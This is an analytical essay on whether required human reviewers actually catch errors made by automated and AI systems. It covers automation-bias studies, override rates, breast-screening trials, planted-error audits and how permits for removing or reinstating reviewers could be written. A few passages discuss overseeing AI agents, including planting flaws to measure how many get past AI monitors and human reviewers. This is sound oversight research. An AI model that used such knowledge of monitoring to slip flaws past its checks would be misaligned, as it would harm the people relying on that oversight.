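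Both studies predate the current generation of language models, but a newer trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, found much the same effect. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT available. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice was sound. The sample was small, but the doctors knew that such systems make mistakes and were free to ignore the advice.

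Bias is harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the EU's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make mock hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They followed recommendations from a discriminatory AI as readily as those from a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and some wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the system.

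The reviewers probably could not have done much better one case at a time. If software marks women down slightly, each woman's rejection may still look reasonable. The pattern appears only when somebody compares hundreds of decisions, so an auditor who does that would help more than a more conscientious reviewer on each file.

### Signing off

*Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that in 0.58% of cases, clerks in Poland's job centres changed the category the algorithm had assigned. The system was a scored questionnaire, far simpler than current AI, and the government has since abolished it. This remains one of the few cases in which outsiders can see how often officials used their formal power to override a system's decisions.

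*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a ProPublica investigation, used internal records to show that doctors at the American insurer Cigna refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared the test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and flagged mismatches for a doctor to sign. A former Cigna doctor described signing off on refusals 50 at a time.

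Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software was a simple sorting tool that matched codes and involved no AI. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care, and mostly concerned common, inexpensive tests. Those points matter because a patient who gets a bill is better off than one who can't get the test, and if the codes really don't match, reading the medical file closely might rarely change the decision.

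But the reply defends the software, not the doctors' contribution. Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. Nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, let alone decide whether an unusual symptom justified the test. All the refusals might have been correct even if the doctors added nothing except a signature.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Poland's figure looks damning, but a low override rate can mean either that the reviewers are asleep or that the machine is good. If a system is wrong in a share *p* of cases, reviewers catch a share *d* of those errors, and they wrongly overturn a share *f* of correct results, then

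override rate = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

The same override rate can come from very different offices. Each row below has 58 overrides in 10,000 cases, which is Poland's 0.58%.

| Errors by the system | Errors corrected | Correct results overturned | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 58 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 50 | 8 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 8 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 58 | 0% |

Reviewers have to override a decision to correct it, so *d* can be no higher than the override rate divided by *p*. If the Polish algorithm put one job seeker in ten in the wrong category, the clerks corrected at most 5.8% of its errors. If it was wrong once in 200 cases, they could have corrected all of its errors.

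Low detection is much the more likely explanation, because the clerks were short of time and training and some managers discouraged overrides. But the 0.58% figure could not establish this without what is known about the offices. The physicians' agreement figures in Utah and the acceptance rates for coding agents have the same weakness.

High override rates are also hard to interpret, since a nervous or hostile reviewer may overturn many good decisions. Time per case is more useful when it is very short, because nobody can really review a case in 1.2 seconds. A longer time doesn't prove that the reviewer thought hard, since a person can stare at a screen for ten minutes.

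A direct test is better than either. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and override accurately. They contrast this with a checklist, on which a company might tick a box for having told staff about automation bias. A checklist is cheap, but a company may pass it with oversight that doesn't work. They also see practical problems with testing. It needs specialists and money, the results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test as staff and software change. For some errors, such as unfairness, people may not agree on the right answer.

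### When people and AI do better together

The best evidence that required reviewers catch errors comes from breast screening in Sweden. Between 2021 and 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which software scored each mammogram for risk. In the software group, one radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores and two read those with the highest, with the software's marks to help them.

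| | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| False alarms | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Cancers that emerged between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |

Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the detection and workload results, and Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the later cancers. The difference in later cancers could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that the lighter workload led radiologists to miss many more dangerous tumours. The software is now several years old. The trial followed real patients, unlike most of the experiments on automation bias.

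MASAI shows that radiologists with AI can outperform radiologists without it. It doesn't show how many of the software's mistakes the radiologists corrected, because no group relied on the software alone. The result is compatible with Dratsch and colleagues' finding, because radiologists may gain more from a good system's correct advice than they lose by following its occasional bad advice.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone made this distinction systematically in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). They pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so their data, too, mostly concern older systems. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

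The results depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Adding the AI improved on people's results by 0.46 when people were better, but adding people made results worse than the AI's by 0.54 when the AI was better. People who are good at a task are presumably also good at judging when to ignore bad advice about it. Combining people and AI also tended to worsen results on decisions, such as classifying images. Combinations did better at creating things, such as text, but only about a tenth of the results concerned creation.

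Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial of 50 American doctors is an example of the second pattern. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases and those who couldn't scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. As AI improves, more tasks will fit this pattern. Requiring a person to review a system that is already more accurate than they are may then make decisions worse, unless the reviewer knows something the system doesn't.

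### Which tasks, workloads and error rates favour detection?

Reviewers sometimes have information that helps them catch a tool's errors. In Allegheny County's child-welfare service, a technical fault caused the screening tool to show staff some incorrect risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, but they had taken the call about the child and could look up the family's records, so they noticed when a score made no sense.

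People are most likely to catch errors on tasks of this kind, where they have separate information and can recognise an error from a single case. A safety driver can see the cyclist directly, whatever the car's sensors report. Radiologists can examine the image themselves, although a wrong suggestion may influence what they see. The hiring managers in the European experiment had little chance of recognising discrimination from one application. Someone who sees only the machine's summary of a file is even less able to catch errors.

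Reviewers need enough time for each case, and they must not have handled so many that they respond to the next one automatically. Anthropic's testers, for instance, refused dangerous commands less often late in a session than early on. No study has found a number of cases per hour that suits every job, since a prescription takes longer to check than a photograph. It is easier to find the minimum time a particular review needs, by timing a careful person who does it properly. Staff who work five times as fast are probably not doing the review properly.

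Rare errors are harder to catch. In a 2005 laboratory study of visual search, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for a tool among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer checking a good AI system for errors faces a similar task, though the experiment did not involve AI. MASAI may have reduced the problem by concentrating the likely cancers in a smaller set of scans that two people read.

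When errors are rare, false alarms also do more total harm. If a missed error and a false alarm are equally harmful, a reviewer improves the results only when *p* × *d* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *f*, where *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly flags. Even a reviewer who catches 80% of errors can therefore flag only a small share of correct outputs before making the results worse.

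| System's error rate | Largest share of correct results the reviewer can overturn before doing net harm |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8.9% |
| 1% | 0.81% |
| 0.1% | 0.08% |

If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who catches four in five of its errors still does net harm by overturning more than about one in 1,250 of its correct results. Reviewers can overturn more correct results where a false alarm does little harm, as when a driver brakes unnecessarily or a doctor orders a quick second test. That helps explain why Waymo's operators are an exception to the rule about rare errors. They could take over on a slight suspicion, and they saw the result at once.

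People are therefore most likely to catch errors when a system is new and its errors are frequent and fairly obvious. This supports using safety drivers and full review at the start of a staged permit. The risky period comes later, when errors are rare enough that the overseer gets bored, but some still matter. Uber's car had reached that point in Tempe. Its fleet had driven the route 50,000 times, but the software could not recognise a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

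## How can a condition be written so that the person's presence does some good?

Uber's car had a safety driver when it crashed in Tempe, so a rule that only required one would not have prevented the crash. A more useful rule would have limited how long the driver drove in a shift, required a camera to check where the driver was looking, and made Uber test how many hazards its drivers noticed. Uber adopted the first two measures itself only after the crash.

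### What to put in the clauses

Suppose a regulator wants physicians to review an AI's prescription renewals. An inspector can check compliance with the clauses on the right, whereas vague wording would let the company decide what counts as a review. The figures are only examples.

| What the reviewer needs | Vague wording | A clause an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Information | "Access to relevant information" | The reviewer sees the patient's record and latest blood tests, and records a decision before seeing the AI's |
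| Time | "Adequate time" | No more than 60 reviews in a six-hour shift, and no pay by volume |
| Training | "Appropriate training" | The reviewer has caught at least 80% of the errors in a practice set that includes the system's past failures |
| Power to stop | "May override the system" | A refusal takes effect at once, without a manager's approval |
| Protection | "No retaliation" | The employer may not penalise refusals made in good faith or set a target for agreement |

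Overseers need evidence beyond the machine's own conclusion. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, no sensor measured how much water covered the reactor, and one instrument wrongly indicated that an open valve was closed. Crootof and colleagues offer as a better model the American rules on automatic train control, which require designers to give the operator timely feedback on what the system is doing and why, and enough warning before the operator has to act.

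For AI agents, the evidence should include the steps they took, since *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. Even then, people may check the wrong things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

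Explanations from the AI are a poor substitute for independent evidence. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer is more promising, and Green reports that it can improve results. But it takes about as long as deciding the case from scratch, so the company loses much of the saving it wanted from the AI.

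Airport security already limits workload. EU rules quoted by CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, normally allow screeners to examine X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, followed by at least ten minutes off. A daily cap on cases would be harder to evade than a minimum time per case, because a reviewer can meet a minimum by opening a file and waiting. With a daily cap and a fixed wage, a reviewer gains little by rushing. If a careful review takes six minutes, a reviewer can complete 60 in a six-hour shift.

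The EDPS recommends training operators on cases in which the system failed, which can reduce automation bias. Green notes that training doesn't eliminate the bias, so a practical test is better than a certificate of attendance, which proves little. After the Boeing 737 Max crashes, simulator tests showed that pilots used the wrong procedures for emergencies involving the plane's automated controls, and Boeing then recommended simulator training.

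The power to stop a system does little good if the person who holds it expects to suffer for using it. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. According to the EDPS, staff could in theory override the notices, but performance targets rewarded volume and many staff processed them without proper review.

Sometimes the threat to a person who overrules a system comes from outside the workplace. Crootof and colleagues describe American software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. Its maker insists that the score doesn't replace a doctor's judgement, but a doctor who overrules it risks prosecution for overprescribing. Protecting that doctor would require a promise from prosecutors and licensing boards as well as from the employer.

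### How many clean cases are enough?

These clauses make the reviewer more likely to catch errors, but they don't specify when the reviewer can leave. If a system makes serious errors in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* cases contain none is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a rule of thumb uses 3/*n* as the 95% upper limit on the error rate. If reviewers have found no serious errors after 250 cases, the limit is 1.2%. After 1,250, the number of patients in the first two phases of Utah's original contract, it is 0.24%. If reviewers notice only half of the errors, both limits double.

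| Cases with no serious error found | Possible errors per 100,000 if reviewers catch all of them | If reviewers catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 1,250 | 240 | 480 |
| 30,000 | 10 | 20 |

The true rates may be far lower, since these are only the highest that fit the record reasonably well. Whether they are acceptable depends on what the system replaces. If doctors working alone approve a harmful renewal in 2% of cases, 250 clean cases suggest that the software does better, but only if the reviewers catch every error. If they catch half, the limit rises to 2.4%, and the record no longer shows that the software does better than the doctors.

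Medical researchers face the same problem. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors and puts low-risk patients in ordinary beds. If none of the first 100 patients comes to harm, the risk could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that anyone who reports no harm should explain how thoroughly they looked for it.

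A clean record may also be too much to expect. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, planned to follow 1,250 patients and calculated the same 0.24% limit for liver problems. But a few such problems were expected anyway, so the study included comparison groups. An AI trial could include a comparison group in which doctors handle similar cases without the software.

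A permit should therefore specify what happens after a serious error, including whether the count of cases restarts. Otherwise the company and its critics will argue about it afterwards, when each knows which answer suits them. One serious error in 250 cases raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.9%, and three raise it to 3.1%. The calculation also assumes that later cases resemble the earlier ones and that the software stays the same, so a major update should restart at least part of the count.

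### Planting errors

An auditor can estimate what share of errors reviewers catch by planting some and counting how many they find. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 89%. Catching 160 of 200 narrows the interval to about 74% to 85%. A cautious regulator would use the low end of the interval. At 67%, 250 cases in which reviewers found no serious errors are still compatible with about 1,800 serious errors per 100,000 cases.

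Many airports run such tests during normal work. Software projects images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags, records whether the screener notices, and gives immediate feedback. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners' scores predicted how well they caught real prohibited items that auditors tried to get past them, which is good evidence that tests with planted errors measure a useful skill.

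Judging an individual screener takes many test images. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. If a low score has consequences for the screener, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally over 0.9. By the formula they used, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images per screener, and reaching 0.9 would take about 390.

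The airport planted images in 2.9% of bags, so a screener would see 100 of them in about 3,400 bags. At that rate, a physician reviewing 60 renewals a day would need 57 working days to see 100 planted cases. Regulators can judge a whole team much sooner by pooling its members' results.

The screeners knew the airport was testing them but not which bags contained a test. This probably made them more alert, which is a benefit if the testing never stops. If a company tests its reviewers only in the week before an inspection, the results will make them look more alert than they usually are.

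A breast screening experiment suggests how much an open test can overstate detection in ordinary work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same images in an open test, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12%. The settings differed in other ways too, but a regulator who relied on the open test would have expected far fewer missed cancers in ordinary work.

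Secret tests are an ethical problem because they deceive the people who take them. Evans and colleagues had approval from an ethics board and written consent from all 14 radiologists, who didn't know when the test cases would appear. That arrangement seems fair for employees too, especially if the employer uses early results for training instead of discipline.

The tests must not harm anyone else either. Evans and colleagues gave the planted cases fictitious names and kept them out of the official records. A company that plants a bad prescription must be able to keep it from reaching a pharmacy if the reviewer misses it. Safety drivers need to be tested in a simulator or on a closed track, since nobody should send a pedestrian in front of a test car. However, drivers may pay more attention there than on a public road.

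Reviewers might also respond to planted errors by rejecting more correct cases as well as more faulty ones. In one experiment in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, which simulated screening, adding fake targets raised detection but almost tripled false alarms, to about 20%. An audit should therefore include correct cases and count how many the reviewers wrongly reject.

Planted errors can become stale or easy to recognise. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* forbids any warning that a test image is coming and requires authorities to check that the images are realistic and up to date. In Britain, an outside company assesses the image collections, and an airport must change 10% of a collection to renew its approval, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *Threat Image Projection*. Such rules help, but planted errors can only test for faults that somebody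 has thought of.

Records of real errors can fill part of that gap. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record defects in AI-generated work, how serious they were, and whether they were found during review, afterwards or only once the work was in use. If reviewers find 60 defects and 40 more are found later, the reviewers caught at most 60%, because other defects may still be undiscovered.

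*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws throughout AI agents' work and measuring how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. That total matters most for safety, but a regulator deciding whether to keep the human reviewers also needs to know how many flaws they caught that the monitors missed.

None of this has to be expensive. At six minutes each, 50 planted cases take five hours to review. If a specialist charges $150 an hour and spends an hour on each case, preparing the set costs $7,500. Small companies could share a set, although reviewers would eventually learn to recognise the cases.

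### Counting people or measuring results

A regulator that can measure what reviewers achieve may not need to specify how many there are. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and 29.6% of the second's. A rule requiring review of 30% of cases would have been enough for only the second system.

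Rules that count people are easiest to evade when an inspector can see that someone is present but not what they are doing. A company can meet a ratio of one reviewer per 1,000 cases by hiring people with no training, or by making reviewing a second job for existing staff. Counting works better when most of the benefit comes from simply having someone there, as when a second pilot can take over from one who has fallen ill.

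A company can most easily evade a rule that measures results when it times its own responses and chooses the measure. Suppose a robotaxi operator answers 95 calls for help in one minute each and five in an hour each. Its average is just under four minutes, although five cars blocked the road for an hour. It could also start timing when a worker opens the request instead of when the car stops. A better rule would start timing at the first request, take the time from the emergency service's records, and limit the slowest responses as well as the average.

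Measured results are also a poor guide to rare emergencies, such as a citywide power cut. California's legislators dropped SB 1246's fixed staffing ratio but kept a duty to record response times, which will be most useful for judging performance on ordinary days. A drill in which hundreds of cars request help at once could test the staffing before a real blackout happens. If drills are impractical, a minimum number of staff may be the best rule available.

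*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* suggests a more informative measure of delay for AI agents. It divides the total into the time from the agent's action to an automatic warning, from the warning to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. If most of the delay comes before the warning, hiring more reviewers won't help much.

### Who has to prove that oversight works?

Regulators often accept a human reviewer as a safeguard until someone shows that the review doesn't work. Green would reverse this for government algorithms and assume that oversight is ineffective unless the agency proves that it works. The agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all, based on its accuracy and how much the decision needs human discretion. He would ban some uses, such as predictive policing, because better oversight cannot fix an unjust purpose.

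The agency would then run experiments, first with ordinary people, because they are cheap to recruit, and then with the professionals who would use the system. It would publish the results before seeking public approval. Green models the approval step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the algorithm.

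The experiments would expose oversight that fails even under good conditions, but they would be less likely to detect boredom after six months in the job, so the later monitoring may matter more. The public vote can help decide whether people want an algorithm in court or in a welfare office, but councillors are poorly placed to judge a detection rate.

Crootof and colleagues would first require regulators or companies to state why the person is there. A company that admits its truck driver is there to satisfy a union would face different questions from one that expects the driver to prevent crashes. Because companies have little reason to volunteer an embarrassing answer, Crootof and colleagues suggest lighter scrutiny for those that describe the role well and penalties for those that don't.

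They would then regulate the software, the worker and the employer as one system. American rail rules, for example, require companies to record their assumptions about how people will perform and compare them with what happens in service. If Uber had written down its assumption that drivers would notice a pedestrian without an alert, its own recordings of drivers looking at their phones would have contradicted that assumption.

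Crootof and colleagues would sometimes replace the person with another safeguard. Performance standards and audits can reduce errors, making companies pay for harm can hold them accountable, and a right to contest decisions can protect people's dignity without a reviewer in every case. For example, an audit would suit the discriminatory hiring software in the European experiment.

Companies covered by the EU's AI Act don't yet know how they will have to prove their oversight is effective. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass, because a company can always argue afterwards that it did its best. They suggest combining checklists with experiments, perhaps by requiring an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result.

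It might be better to use checklists for some requirements and tests for others. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that the stop button works, that reviewers see the right records and that nobody exceeds the daily limit. Checking whether reviewers catch errors requires a test every time, even if every item on the checklist is met. Langer and colleagues worry that small businesses may avoid AI altogether if the rules are too uncertain. For these businesses, the regulator could accept the supplier's test results if the business uses the system in the way it was tested.

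### Removing the person and bringing them back

A permit should state in advance what evidence would end the requirement. For prescription renewals, it might require 3,000 consecutive cases without a serious error, detection of at least 80% of planted errors, and no major software change during those cases. Publishing these terms makes it harder for the company to demand an early end to the requirement and for the regulator to keep changing the standard.

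Someone independent should decide whether the company has met the conditions. The company has an interest in the answer, and so does a profession that would lose the work. An agency that launched a programme may also want it to succeed. The EDPS describes proposals by the researcher Johann Laux to rotate the people who supervise AI systems or limit their terms, so that they don't grow too close to the companies, and to publish the results of tests of human oversight.

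The condition also needs terms for reinstating the requirement after it has been lifted. European aviation security has unusually clear terms of this kind, though they apply to screening equipment. The European Commission can suspend its approval of a type of machine without notice if it learns that the machine doesn't meet its standard. Airports must then add other safeguards where necessary to keep using the machines they already have. The Commission can restore its approval once the equipment meets the standard again.

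For AI, the trigger could be an error count from a random audit. Suppose a permit allows one serious error per 1,000 cases, and auditors check 5,000 cases a year and catch every error. A system exactly at the limit would average five errors a year. If the reviewer returns after six errors, chance alone would cause a return in 38% of years. If the trigger is ten, that falls to 3%, and a system whose error rate has tripled would still set it off 93% of the time. The regulator should also act at once on a single error that reveals a dangerous fault.

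A condition can restore human checks only where problems appear. The FRA's track waiver, for example, restores twice-weekly inspections only on the group of lines that exceeded a limit. Similarly, an AI prescriber that makes mistakes with blood thinners could lose permission to prescribe those drugs on its own but keep it for blood pressure pills.

A company can restore human review only if it still has people to do it. If each reviewer handles 60 renewals a day, a service handling 100,000 a year would need about seven full-time reviewers. A company that has dismissed them all will have a strong reason to ask for more time. The permit should require it to keep trained staff on call, or to reduce its volume or stop until it can hire them.

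### The cost of delay

Critics can reply that these demands delay systems that are already safer than humans. Suppose people make a serious error in 0.5% of cases and a new system makes one in 0.1%. If the service handles 100,000 cases a month, each month of delay causes 400 avoidable errors, which a regulator who counts only AI errors would miss.

That is a strong argument against requiring perfection, but someone still has to establish the 0.1%. The testing needn't add much delay if it happens while the company is already allowed to operate with a reviewer. Auditors can plant errors from the first day and use the same cases to measure how well people do without the AI, which regulators often don't know.

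Good measurements can also justify ending the requirement early. If reviewers catch almost nothing that the software misses and overturn many correct results, their presence is doing harm. Without measurements, the regulator might keep the requirement for years because nobody wants to be responsible for removing a safeguard.

For very rare harms, no practical trial can supply enough evidence. Showing that serious errors occur less than once in 100,000 cases requires 300,000 cases without one, which would take one reviewer 20 years at 60 cases a day. A regulator that insists on this before removing the reviewer is close to refusing permission. It would do better to require convincing evidence that the system makes no more serious errors than people do now, and to keep auditing the system after the reviewer has gone.
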